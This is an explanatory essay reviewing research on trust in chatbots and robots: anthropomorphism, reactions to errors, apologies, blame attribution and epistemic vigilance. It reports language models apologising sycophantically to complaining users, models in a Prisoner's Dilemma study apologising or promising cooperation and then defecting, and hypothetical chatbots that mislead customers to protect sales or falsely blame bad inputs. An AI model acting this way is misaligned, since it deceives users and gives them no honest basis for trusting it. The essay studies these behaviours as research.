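The same answer seems slightly more accurate when people hear it as well as read it. In the experiment reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans put 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated chatbot. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and were otherwise identical.

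Participants who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate. Based on the statistical model's coefficients, the effect on accuracy ratings was only about an eighth of the typical spread between participants. The voice did not affect how trustworthy they found the system overall, or how likely they said they were to check its answers against other sources.

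Using the word "I" did not make the system seem more human-like. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but it had the opposite effect on answers about careers. The researchers speculate that a system that says "I" may sound like an expert when the subject is medication and like someone with an opinion when the subject is careers.

Participants who found the system more human-like also tended to find it more trustworthy. This correlation is weak evidence that human-likeness creates trust, because the voice made the system seem more human-like without making it seem more trustworthy. The human-likeness questionnaire also included a question about how competent the system seemed, so some of the correlation came from overlap between the two measures.

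*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found, among 1,530 Americans, that the voice made the system seem more human-like and more accurate, and that "I" had no general effect. Participants aged 18 to 26 trusted the system less than older people did and saw it as less human-like, but the voice affected all generations similarly.

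#### Warmth and competence

Friendliness can also make a chatbot seem human-like. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the manner of a working chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 2.0, over more than 2,000 interactions. The 115 participants (average age 21) talked to it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

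For 58 of them, hidden instructions separately set the chatbot's warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability and coherence) to minimal, medium or maximal. The table shows how much participants' average ratings, on 7-point scales, changed from the minimal to the maximal setting.

| Rating | More warmth | More competence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.3 | No significant change |
| Trust | +0.6 | +2.3 |
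| Usefulness | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Frustration | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.8 | +0.4 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem human, but trust depended mostly on competence. Nearly all of the change came between the minimal and medium settings, so making an already friendly chatbot friendlier had little effect. Participants also rated the more competent chatbot almost a point warmer, which suggests they did not fully separate the two traits.

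The other 57 participants talked to chatbots that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood the user's state of mind. When the chatbot appeared to share the user's feelings, it seemed more human-like, but here too that did not raise trust.

Participants in this experiment could see the incompetence, unlike a customer who is given a false refund deadline. Customers would probably rate a chatbot that gives the wrong date fluently and politely as both warm and competent until they found the correct date. Its friendliness would earn it a little trust, even though friendliness is not evidence that the date is correct.

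### What kind of mind the user sees

The studies of voice and manner suggest that people's beliefs about what a system's mind can do matter more than whether they think it has one. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested this with 410 Americans, who compared the populations of two countries in each of 40 trials. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time.

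Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT is of each of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings fell into two groups that closely resemble agency and experience. ChatGPT averaged 59 on the first group, intelligence, which included planning, reasoning and knowing, but only 12 on the second, experience, which included fear, guilt and happiness.

When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. The two kinds of perceived mind had opposite links with switching:

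- People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale.
- People who credited it with more experience took its advice somewhat less often. This link was weaker (p = .042), and its size depended on how intelligent they thought ChatGPT was.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI with emotions to be volatile or biased. If so, the result could reverse for relationship advice, where an adviser without feelings might seem less qualified. The study is also correlational, so people who already liked taking ChatGPT's advice may have rated it as more intelligent for that reason.

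The opposite links could help explain why Chen's companion video left reliance unchanged. The video raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities, and their effects on reliance may have cancelled out.

People's reported trust did not always match their behavior. Those who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious reported trusting it more in general (a correlation of 0.25) but, if anything, took its advice slightly less often (−0.10). Researchers using only a questionnaire would have concluded that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people rely on it.

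Bad advice did little to put participants off. They took the advice about as often in the second half of the task as in the first, and those who happened to get worse advice took it about as often as those who got better advice. The researchers apparently never told them which answers were right, so, like the customer before she found the real deadline, they probably didn't know when the advice was wrong. A study can test whether human-likeness protects a system after a failure only if participants notice the failure.

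### After a noticed failure

Researchers have made two opposite predictions about how people react when a human-like AI says something false. The cushioning prediction is that people forgive it more easily, because they expect humans to make mistakes but expect computers to be nearly perfect. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule shows how this could work. One misquote counted much more heavily against the chatbot when the customer expected careful chatbots to be almost perfect, and she might expect more slips from a chatbot that resembles a busy shop assistant.

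The disappointment prediction is that a name, a face or a friendly manner makes people expect more of a system, so the same failure falls further short of their expectations. Both predictions could hold, because the customer might expect a human-like chatbot to make more slips than a plain one but also to be better at understanding her problem and fixing it.

#### Evidence for cushioning

The best-known evidence comes from three experiments in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (an animated human-like figure) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up longer when the adviser was more human-like, which the researchers call *trust resilience*. This advantage largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust in a human-like way, which suggests that behaviour after a failure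 can matter more than appearance.

The effect may not be robust. In a later replication, 60 people guessed the meanings of foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, whose reliability fell from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for the four advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. An experiment with synthetic voices, which *Believing Anthropomorphism* cites, also fits badly with cushioning. Participants invested more money with a system that had a standard southern English accent than with one that had a regional accent, but only when the system gave good returns.

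#### Evidence for disappointment

The main evidence on the other side comes from customer service. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) analysed conversations between a telecommunications company's chatbot and its customers, and ran four experiments. When customers were already angry, a human-like chatbot left them less satisfied, lowered their opinion of the company and made them less willing to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry slightly preferred the human-like chatbot.

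In *Humanizing Chatbots* (2019), Hadi, one of the researchers, describes two versions of a chatbot. One introduced itself as Jamie, the customer service assistant, and the other as an automated service centre. People who met Jamie rated the company 3.5 out of 7, while those who met the automated centre rated it 4.1.

Crolic and colleagues attribute the result to expectations. Angry people badly want a particular outcome, so they suffer most when someone fails to deliver it. They also tend to blame others and want to punish them. The result agrees with Joo's finding that human-like details increased blame for an AI, except that here the company suffered too.

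Other marketing research has found the reverse, with customers more likely to avoid a brand after a failure by a less human-like chatbot. *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) found little sign that human-likeness affected trust. Participants used customer-service chatbots that sometimes failed to keep up the conversation. These failures damaged trust, but the damage did not carry over to the next task. Law and colleagues also call this trust resilience, but their finding concerns how quickly people recover, while de Visser's concerns whether a human-like manner protects a system.

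#### Tests with language models

The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues can test the two predictions, though they did not present it that way. Incompetence should reduce trust in a warm chatbot less than in a cold one if human-likeness softens reactions to failure, and more if it leads to disappointment. Trust fell by about 2.3 points between maximal and minimal competence, and warmth did not noticeably change the size of the fall (p = .900 for the interaction).

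With 58 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a half-point difference. Participants also encountered competent and incompetent versions of the chatbot one after another, which is different from being let down by an adviser they trusted. But an effect large enough to dominate people's reactions would probably have been visible.

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. People who watched the companion video saw more of a mind in language models, but they did not stick with Theta's self-contradictory answers noticeably more or less than people who watched no video. Only the machine video clearly changed how people treated those answers.

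### What explains the conflict?

Mood has the strongest support as an explanation, because Crolic and colleagues found that angry and calm customers reacted differently to human-like chatbots within the same research. It also fits the customer with the shoes, who was presumably calm when she asked about the deadline and might have been a little pleased by a friendly chatbot with a name. She is likely to be angry when she returns two months later to complain, and the same chatbot could then make things worse. Applying the explanation to her is partly a guess, though, because people in the customer-service studies were angry before they talked to the chatbot, not because it had told them something false.

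Some of the remaining difference probably comes from what the studies measured. De Visser and colleagues studied trust in an adviser, while Crolic and colleagues studied satisfaction and opinions of the company. A person can keep believing a chatbot's answers and still resent the company that made her talk to it. Questionnaires may also exaggerate the effect of human-likeness. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human-likeness affected what people said about trust more than what they did, which depended more on the accuracy of the advice.

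The type of failure may also matter, but its effect is hard to isolate because the experiments differ in many other ways. If people expect a human-like chatbot to make mistakes but also to be helpful, they should forgive a wrong fact more easily than a refusal to deal with a complaint. De Visser's advisers gave bad advice, whereas Crolic's customers wanted a problem solved, so the results fit this idea but don't confirm it.

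Expectations of machines have also changed since 2016. Cushioning depends on people assuming that a plain computer is almost never wrong. People who have read the notices under a chatbot's text box, or heard about hallucinations, may no longer assume this. They would then give a plain chatbot some of the forgiveness they once gave only to human-like machines, which could partly explain why the newer experiments with language models find so little difference between the two.

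Both predictions concern failures of ability and leave out cases where the user suspects a lie. Participants in the language model experiments weren't asked whether they thought a wrong answer was deliberate, but that belief could change the effect of a friendly manner. If the customer thinks the chatbot read an old page, its friendliness may help her see an honest mistake, but if she thinks it was protecting sales, its friendliness may look like part of the deception. A chatbot presented as a companion would then have more goodwill to lose than one presented as a search box.

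## When does an AI's apology for a mistake restore trust?

Experiments suggest that an AI's apology restores a little trust on average, and that it may help more with people who think a machine can feel. Explaining the cause of the mistake often works better than a bare "sorry", although the effect depends on which cause the system gives. Nearly all of this evidence concerns errors. Apologies for apparent lies can backfire, as the experiments with Echo and the driving assistant showed.

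### Three wrong boxes

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested whether the effect of an apology depends on how much of a mind people see in the robot. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk to work in a simulated warehouse. A robot picked up ten boxes, one at a time, and the participant approved or rejected each box after comparing its serial number with a number on a monitor. Participants gained a point for each correct decision and lost a point for each wrong one, and the highest scorers earned a $5 bonus.

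For four of the five groups of 80 participants, the robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. These groups differed in how the robot responded each time:

- It apologised: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
- It denied the mistake: "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong."
- It made a promise: "I'll do better next time and get the right box."
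- It said nothing.

In the fifth group, the robot made no mistakes. A comparison with the group whose robot said nothing confirmed that each wrong box reduced trust.

Participants rated the robot's agency and experience after a short training session, before it made any of these mistakes. They then rated their trust in it before each mistake and again after its response. Esterwood and Robert subtracted the first trust rating from the second, so a negative result means trust fell. They looked at how this change varied with how much experience people saw in the robot.

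After an apology, trust changed 0.44 points more favourably for each extra point of perceived experience. The difference was 0.32 points after a denial, 0.15 after silence and about zero after a promise. Perceived agency did not significantly affect how well any of the messages worked.

Suppose Amir rates the robot's capacity to feel at 1 and Beth, who is otherwise like him, rates it at 3. The table shows how much more favourable Beth's change in trust should be than Amir's.

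| Robot's response | Difference per point of perceived experience | Difference between Beth and Amir | Part of that difference beyond silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Denial | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Silence | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Promise | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.32 |

If Amir loses a full point of trust after the robot gets a box wrong and apologizes, Beth should lose only about 0.12 points. Only 0.58 points of that 0.88-point difference seem to depend on the apology, because Beth would probably have been more lenient than Amir even if the robot had said nothing.

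Esterwood and Robert think the reason is sincerity. Someone who believes a robot can't feel regret has no reason to take its apology seriously. This could explain Amir's reaction to "I'm sorry". It is less obvious why Beth would be more receptive to a denial, since she has just read the serial number and can see the box is wrong. Perhaps she thinks a robot with feelings believes what it says.

The result for promises is harder to explain. Esterwood and Robert expected promises to work better on people who saw more agency in the robot, since keeping a promise requires an intention to change, but they found no sign of this. After its first promise, the robot brought two correct boxes, then another wrong one, and made the same promise again. A promise can be broken, unlike an apology, so participants may have judged the promise by what the robot did next rather than by what they thought it felt.

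#### How firm is the result?

The three wrong boxes can't have influenced the ratings of the robot's mind, because participants gave those ratings first. Dawtry and Callan's military study had the same strength.

However, Esterwood and Robert measured perceived experience rather than assigning it. People who think a robot can feel may also be more sociable, fonder of robots or more easily moved by polite words, and any of these traits could make an apology work better. The slope of 0.15 after silence was not significant on its own, but it may be a sign that such people are more forgiving whatever the robot says.

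That is why the comparison with silence matters more than whether each slope differs from zero. Only the slope for apologies differed reliably from the slope for silence (p = .025). The slope for denials did not (p = .147), so the claim that denials work better on people who see feelings in a robot has much weaker support than the paper's summary suggests. Even the result for apologies is fragile, because it is one of six such comparisons in the same model, three for experience and three for agency, and would not remain significant after a strict correction for that number. Its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.54 per point, so the 0.58-point difference between Beth and Amir could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.08.

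Removing participants during the study may also have biased its results. Esterwood and Robert ended a session as soon as the participant failed an attention check. They removed 296 people this way, more than two in five of those who started, and recruited replacements. Some of the checks came during the task, after the computer had assigned people to groups. If a robot that kept denying its mistakes made people stop reading carefully, those who remained in that group would have been unusually patient.

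The finding that perceived agency had no effect is also uncertain. The estimate for apologies was −0.25 per point of perceived agency, with a confidence interval from −0.63 to 0.13. That range includes zero, but also an effect as large as that of experience in the opposite direction. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people who see more agency in a robot may hold it more responsible for its mistakes. That would fit Dawtry and Callan's finding that people blame a machine more when they see more agency in it.

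Also, the slopes show for whom an apology works better, which is not the same as showing that it works. One can estimate this from the coefficients in the paper. For someone who gives the robot 4 for agency and 2 for experience, the difference between an apology and silence comes to:

0.05 − (0.25 × 4) + (0.29 × 2) = −0.37

On these figures, an apology would leave this person slightly less trusting than if the AI had said nothing. The estimate is very rough because it relies on the uncertain coefficient for agency. But people generally attribute more agency than experience to machines, so this person is probably more typical than Beth. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that apologies help typical users.

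A company might respond by making its robots seem more capable of feeling. Esterwood and Robert mention a friendly manner as one way to do this but acknowledge that it may be deceptive. The gain would probably be small. The video that presented language models as companions raised ratings of their emotional capacities by about 0.6 points. If the warehouse result is causal and the two scales are comparable, this would improve the effect of an apology by 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.17 points.

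### How much do apologies help on average?

Before the warehouse study, experiments on whether a robot's apology repairs trust had produced mixed results. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they did not and one in which they made things worse. The case closest to a false statement was a study by Natarajan and others, in which a robot gave people bad advice and an apology repaired trust about as well as an explanation did.

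Differences in how people see a robot's mind could produce this kind of disagreement. If apologies work on people like Beth and not on people like Amir, a study's result will depend on how many of each it recruits. People also differ in how readily they trust, and Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that those who are generally inclined to trust were more receptive to a robot's apologies. In the warehouse, people who were more inclined to trust also lost more of their trust after a mistake, perhaps because they had more trust to begin with.

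In a later meta-analysis, Esterwood and Robert combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants in total, to compare each repair strategy with no repair. The overall effect was statistically significant but, in Esterwood's view, too small to matter in practice. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations did best, but that Esterwood thinks researchers need to try something else.

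An apology could have a large effect on some people even though the average effect is small. But a company that knows nothing about a particular user should expect little from adding "I'm sorry" to an error message. The average also comes from studies of robots, many of which made physical mistakes in front of people, whereas chatbot users often learn about a mistake long after it happened, or never.

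Repeated mistakes make repair harder. In another 2023 study, described by the World Economic Forum (2023), Esterwood and Robert found that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three mistakes. In the warehouse study, they report that apologies and denials still worked after several mistakes among people who saw the robot as having a high capacity for experience. Both findings can be true, because a message can recover some trust each time and still leave people less trusting than at the start. However, the warehouse study's statistical test gave no clear evidence that the pattern changed from one mistake to the next, so it provides little evidence of how apologies lose their effect with repetition.

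Esterwood concludes that a robot should master a task before it tries to win back trust. Otherwise the next failure may do damage that the robot can't undo. By the same reasoning, the shop in the refund case should remove last year's page before the chatbot starts apologising for it.

### What chatbots say when they apologise

The warehouse robot's apology was a single sentence with no reason in it. Chatbots tend to produce longer ones, and *Who's Sorry Now* examined which kind people like. Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people conversations in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot's mistake. In each conversation, participants chose between two of three apologies:

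- A *rote* apology, which was just "I'm sorry".
- An *explanatory* apology, which added the cause of the mistake.
- An *empathic* apology, which began "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might have affected Alice.

The chatbot then corrected itself in the same words, whichever apology it had given. Each participant judged all three pairs of apologies for each of three mistakes.

| Chatbot's mistake | Cause in the explanatory apology | Participants' preference |
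|---|---|---|
| It gives the wrong time for a reservation | It did not account for the time zone | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| It suggests nursing or teaching to Alice, who likes problem solving | Its training data contains stereotypes | Empathic over both others |
| It cites an article that doesn't exist | It generates text from patterns without checking it | No reliable preference |

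Across all three mistakes, people preferred explanatory apologies most and rote ones least. About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Those who chose the rote one mostly liked that it was short.

The explanation may have worked for the reservation and not for the invented article partly because of what it implied about the next answer. "I didn't account for the time zone" describes one slip that the chatbot has now corrected, but "I generate responses based on patterns" describes how the chatbot always works, so the replacement citation may also be invented. An honest explanation of a hallucination therefore gives the user a good reason to keep doubting. Participants said they would be less willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after an invented source than after the wrong time.

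Explanations can also sound like excuses, as some participants felt when the chatbot blamed its training data for biased career advice. This was one of the most common reasons people gave for rejecting explanatory apologies in general, at about 12%, behind only unnecessary detail.

In the same study, people who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology (p = .024). This fits poorly with the warehouse robot findings. If apologies depend on perceived feeling, the people who see the least mind in a chatbot should care least for an empathic apology. The agency questions included whether chatbots can understand how others feel, so they overlapped with what other researchers call experience. A separate measure of how human-like people thought chatbots were, which covered emotions and consciousness, did not significantly predict their choices. Ashktorab and colleagues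 suggest that people who see little mind in a chatbot may want more social warmth from it to compensate.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because preferring an apology is different from trusting the chatbot more after it. Someone can find the empathic version more pleasant and still double-check the next answer. Participants had to choose one of two apologies, and no version of the conversation left the apology out, so the study can't show that any apology restored trust. Alice also accepted every correction happily, which may have made all the apologies look more successful than they would be in practice.

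#### Apologies compared with explanations

Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, did include a version without any repair. In their experiment, 357 people used a chatbot in a simulated online shop's customer service. The chatbot either misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all, and then tried one of four repairs:

- It apologised.
- It asked the user questions about the mistake.
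- It gave a *local explanation*, which shows what led to this particular answer.
- It offered *counterfactual options*, which are other interpretations that the user can choose between.

Users were more trusting after the apology, the explanation or the options than after no repair, but not after the questions. Overall, human-like repairs (apologies and questions) and system-like repairs (explanations and options) did not differ significantly.

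It makes sense that the questions failed. In an illustration from TU Dortmund, where Konopka works, the chatbot asks "Could you please point out where I made an error?", which leaves the repair to the user. That would not have helped the customer with the shoes on the day she asked, because she could have pointed out the error only if she already knew the real deadline.

A later article by the same researchers reports an experiment with 261 participants that also measured behaviour. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, human-like and system-like repairs again restored trust about equally, but people were significantly more likely to continue using the chatbot after a system-like explanation.

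An explanation may be more useful than an apology to someone who still has a task to finish. It can show which words in the request led to the mistake, so the user can phrase the next request differently. About 7% of the people who chose explanatory apologies in *Who's Sorry Now* gave this kind of reason. An apology alone may make people feel better about the chatbot without helping them get a better answer.

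A great advantage of the customer-service experiments is that people used a chatbot themselves. But when a chatbot misunderstands a request, its answer is usually visibly off the point, unlike the false refund deadline. The customer with the shoes has also lost her money by the time she hears an apology, while most participants in an online experiment have less at stake.

### Whose fault was it?

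An apology that gives a cause for the mistake can place it with the chatbot or elsewhere. The chatbot could tell the customer that it misread the policy, which researchers call an *internal attribution*, or that the shop had left an old page among its documents, which they call an *external attribution*. An apology with an external attribution is also partly a denial of blame.

The earliest of three studies on this question is Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021). In it, 193 people made 40 investment choices over five rounds with advice from an AI agent, which earned their trust, lost it and then apologised. A human-like agent regained more trust by blaming itself than by blaming something else, while the reverse was true of a machine-like agent.

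In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), an online study with 37 participants, Mahmood and colleagues found that people thought agents that took the blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. The sample is small, and these ratings are not quite ratings of trust. The study concerned voice interactions, and a voice tends to make a system seem more human-like, so its result may be another case of Kim and Song's finding about human-like agents.

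Turel and Cui (2026) obtained the opposite result. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes two experiments in which people received advice from either an AI or a human expert. One task was estimating weights, which have a right answer, and the other was scoring attractiveness, which is subjective. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error. It then gave no apology, a simple apology, an apology that mentioned its own limitations, or an apology that blamed something external, such as a lack of similar images in the data people had given the AI.

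The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who first guesses 60 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 70 has moved half of the way and scores 0.5. After the adviser made an error and apologised, this score fell on average by 0.45 points for the AI and 0.34 points for the human expert.

A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance on its advice or confidence in it. In the weight task, giving a cause for the mistake along with the apology helped restore reliance, and an external cause helped more than an internal one. Giving an external cause also worked better for the AI than for the human expert. None of these effects held in the attractiveness task, where giving a cause made no clear difference.

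#### Why passing the blame might work for a machine

An explanation of a mistake is also evidence about whether the mistake will happen again. When a human adviser says "I was careless", the listener can expect more care next time. People may think that a machine can't try harder, so if an AI's apology attributes a mistake to its own abilities, they will expect the problem to remain. They may not expect this if the apology attributes the mistake to a bad input, because someone can replace the input.

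Suppose the customer thinks the chatbot has a 30% chance of misquoting the next deadline. "I misread the policy" gives her little reason to lower that estimate. If the chatbot instead says, "The shop had left last year's page in my documents, and has now deleted it," she might lower it to 5%. She could therefore reasonably prefer the second apology, even though a person who talked like this might seem to be making excuses.

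This account also fits Kim and Song's results. People may expect a human-like agent to follow human rules, under which accepting blame shows good character and a willingness to improve. They would then judge a machine-like agent more like a tool, and want to know whether the problem is in the tool or in what someone put into it. The weight task fits too, because people have a clearer standard of accuracy there and can see that the AI fell short of it.

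This explanation doesn't fit every finding. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* disliked it when the chatbot blamed its training data for a sexist suggestion, although training data is external in much the same way as missing images. The difference may be that a sexist suggestion, unlike a wrong weight, can insult someone. People who feel insulted want that acknowledged more than they want to hear what caused it. If so, blaming an external cause should work best for plain factual errors. The wrong refund deadline looks like such an error, as long as the customer doesn't suspect the shop of wanting to keep her money.

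A company could exploit this by having its chatbot blame its mistakes on bad inputs, whatever the real cause. An external explanation is useful because it helps customers judge whether the next answer will be right, so a false one would lead them to rely on a chatbot that is still likely to be wrong.

### Is a chatbot's apology empty?

People often accept apologies from machines, but some philosophers think they shouldn't. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that a chatbot produces the words of an apology only because it echoes what humans say. A real apology is something a speaker does with words, so it requires a speaker who can mean them. A morally serious apology also requires someone who can be responsible for the wrong. Magnus and colleagues doubt that a chatbot meets either condition and conclude that chatbot apologies are bullshit.

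*Who's Sorry Now* sets out the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, which helps to show what an AI's apology can lack. Smith's twelve features include stating the facts correctly, acknowledging the harm, having the standing to accept blame, committing to reform, meaning what one says and feeling appropriate emotions such as guilt. Few real apologies have all twelve, and Smith treats the list as an ideal to measure them against. A recording that apologises for the delay while a caller is on hold falls far short of it. The recording acknowledges the delay and reaches the right person, but it has almost none of the other features and gives callers little comfort.

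A chatbot can state the facts and describe the harm. If the philosophers are right, it can't feel guilt, and it isn't clear that it can commit to anything. A customer-service chatbot that starts every conversation afresh has no record of what it promised in earlier ones.

*Who's Sorry Now*, which Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also helped write, sets the problem aside by counting a chatbot's words as an apology if a sincere person saying them would be apologizing. This is a sensible way to study how users react, but it does not show that they have any reason to react that way.

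The best reply to the objection is that an apology can be useful without being sincere. If the chatbot says, "I'm sorry, I was reading last year's policy. You have 30 days," the customer learns which statement was false, what the truth is and why the mistake happened. She can act on all three whether or not the chatbot feels sorry.

But this reply defends everything in the message except "I'm sorry". The apology in Turel and Cui's experiments contained nothing else, and it did not repair trust. Konopka and Wiesche's apology did repair trust, so people don't always treat the words as empty. But if the regret is empty, the trust it restores has no basis, and Amir, who wasn't moved by the robot's apology, judged better than those who were.

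#### Do models act on their apologies?

Even an insincere "sorry" could be informative if systems that say it behave differently afterwards from systems that don't. This may not hold for chatbots. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) cites research on sycophancy in which language models apologise superficially, or reverse their position, to satisfy a user who complains. If the customer had objected that the deadline was 20 days, such a chatbot might have apologised and agreed with her. An apology that follows any complaint, justified or not, is not evidence of a mistake.

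Ufeoshi and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, to test what models do after apologising. In one version, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received none and the other received 10. So each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

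The researchers told each model what had supposedly happened in the previous round and asked whether it wanted to apologise, and why. Each model played against a copy of itself, and both players saw each other's messages before choosing their next move. Varying the penalties and histories across four models produced 8,640 games. The table shows how often the first player cooperated in the main experiment after a round in which both had defected.

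| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Almost always apologised |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Almost always apologised |
| Mistral Large 3 | 49% | 94% |

An apology from Claude was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate, including when it alone had defected in the previous round. In that case, it cooperated in 73% of games if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. After mutual defection, however, Mistral cooperated nearly twice as often when it did not apologise.

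GPT-5.5 and Gemini kept their word most reliably, but their apologies gave the other player little information. They apologised almost every time they had defected, so a player who knew how these models behave would have expected cooperation without reading the message. An apology adds information only if the system sometimes doesn't apologise, and behaves differently afterwards in those cases.

The models' stated reasons were no better a guide. All four sometimes said they were apologising to repair trust, but when Mistral gave this reason after defecting against a cooperative partner, both players defected in about half of the next rounds. In one game, Claude apologised, proposed that both players cooperate and then defected. Ufeoshi and colleagues warn against reading this as deliberate deception, because the model may have confused the options or chosen its move without regard to its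 message.

These results are associations. The models were not told when to apologise, so whatever led Claude to apologise may also have led it to cooperate, and making it apologise more often might not make it more cooperative. Cooperation in a game also differs from accuracy. A closer test for the refund case would give a chatbot an outdated document, record whether it apologises when a user objects, and check whether its next answer is right. Repeating the test with objections to *correct* answers would show whether the chatbot apologises mainly when it is wrong or whenever a user complains.

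#### Putting something behind the apology

One traditional way to make an apology more credible is to have the person apologising give something up. In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let the models add compensation to an apology by taking on some of the other player's penalty points. The models then differed even more sharply. After defecting against a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of 30 games, and both players then cooperated every time. Mistral offered it in all 30 and then defected in 12 of them. Claude offered it in 14 games, and both players cooperated in only three of those, compared with nine of the 16 in which Claude apologised without offering compensation.

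A language model may not care about penalty points, so a payment in points is a weaker signal than money from a person. A company loses real money when it pays, and such payments seem to affect people more consistently. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly broke its partner's trust. Compensation was the most effective repair. It increased trust and people's willingness to work with the robot, and reduced their discomfort.

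Compensation also supplies part of what the philosophers find missing. The shop has the standing to accept blame, even if the chatbot lacks it, and can take the shoes back after the deadline. The customer can then see that somebody has accepted responsibility without believing that the chatbot regrets anything. But according to earlier research that *Who's Sorry Now* reviews, compensation can make people more satisfied at the time, while an apology that acknowledges and explains the mistake does more for their trust and their willingness to return.

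## Do people check more and rely less after an AI has misled them?

People rely less on an AI after it has misled them, but usually only if something outside the conversation shows them the right answer. In a recent set of experiments, people who never saw the right answers followed an always-wrong chatbot about as often as an always-right one. It is less clear whether people also check an AI's answers more after it has misled them, because few researchers have recorded checking. None seems to have compared how much people check after an apparent lie with how much they check after an apparent error.

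### Two theories of when people doubt

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. They compare this to walking through a crowd. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we watch where they are going, mostly without realizing it, and pay more attention if someone looks drunk or aggressive. In their view, the opposite of vigilance is blind trust, so a person can be trusting and vigilant at once.

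People can be vigilant about the source of a claim or about its content. A good source must be both competent and benevolent. People judge content by comparing it with what they already believe. If a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, they have to lose some confidence in either the source or the belief. But comparing only works if they have a relevant belief. The customer with the shoes didn't know the deadline, so the chatbot's answer couldn't have clashed with what she knew.

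The communication researcher Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, puts more weight on trust. He holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from a third party. Without a trigger, the possibility of deception doesn't occur to them. Even a trigger may not be enough to overcome this tendency. In Levine's first experiment on detecting deception, participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still leaned towards believing what they heard.

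Sperber and colleagues object that people must already be paying some attention to recognise a reason for suspicion. They also question a well-known experiment that seems to show automatic belief. Participants read statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. If the researchers distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. But learning that a Monishna isn't a star has no consequences for the reader. The effect disappeared when other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". People may therefore examine a claim more carefully when they have something to lose, as the customer did.

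Both theories predict that people will doubt a chatbot more after one of its falsehoods is exposed. They differ mainly about what happens before then. If people are always somewhat vigilant, they should catch some falsehoods that conflict with what they know. But they should rarely suspect deception until something prompts them to if they assume honesty by default.

#### How far should the doubt spread?

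Neither theory was written about chatbots, but both suggest that a lie should cast doubt on more of a source's statements than an error with a known cause does. A customer who learns that the error came from an old page among the shop's documents has reason to doubt other answers that could come from old pages. If she learns instead that the chatbot was instructed to protect sales, her doubt can reasonably extend to any answer that could affect sales, whatever its topic.

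| The customer's next question | If she knows about the old page | If she knows about the sales instruction |
|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to exchange a coat? | Doubt, because the page may be just as old | Doubt, because a short deadline saves the shop money |
| Is this new jacket waterproof? | Little reason to doubt | Doubt, because the shop wants to sell it |
| How do I get water stains out of suede? | Little reason to doubt | Little reason to doubt, unless the answer recommends a product |

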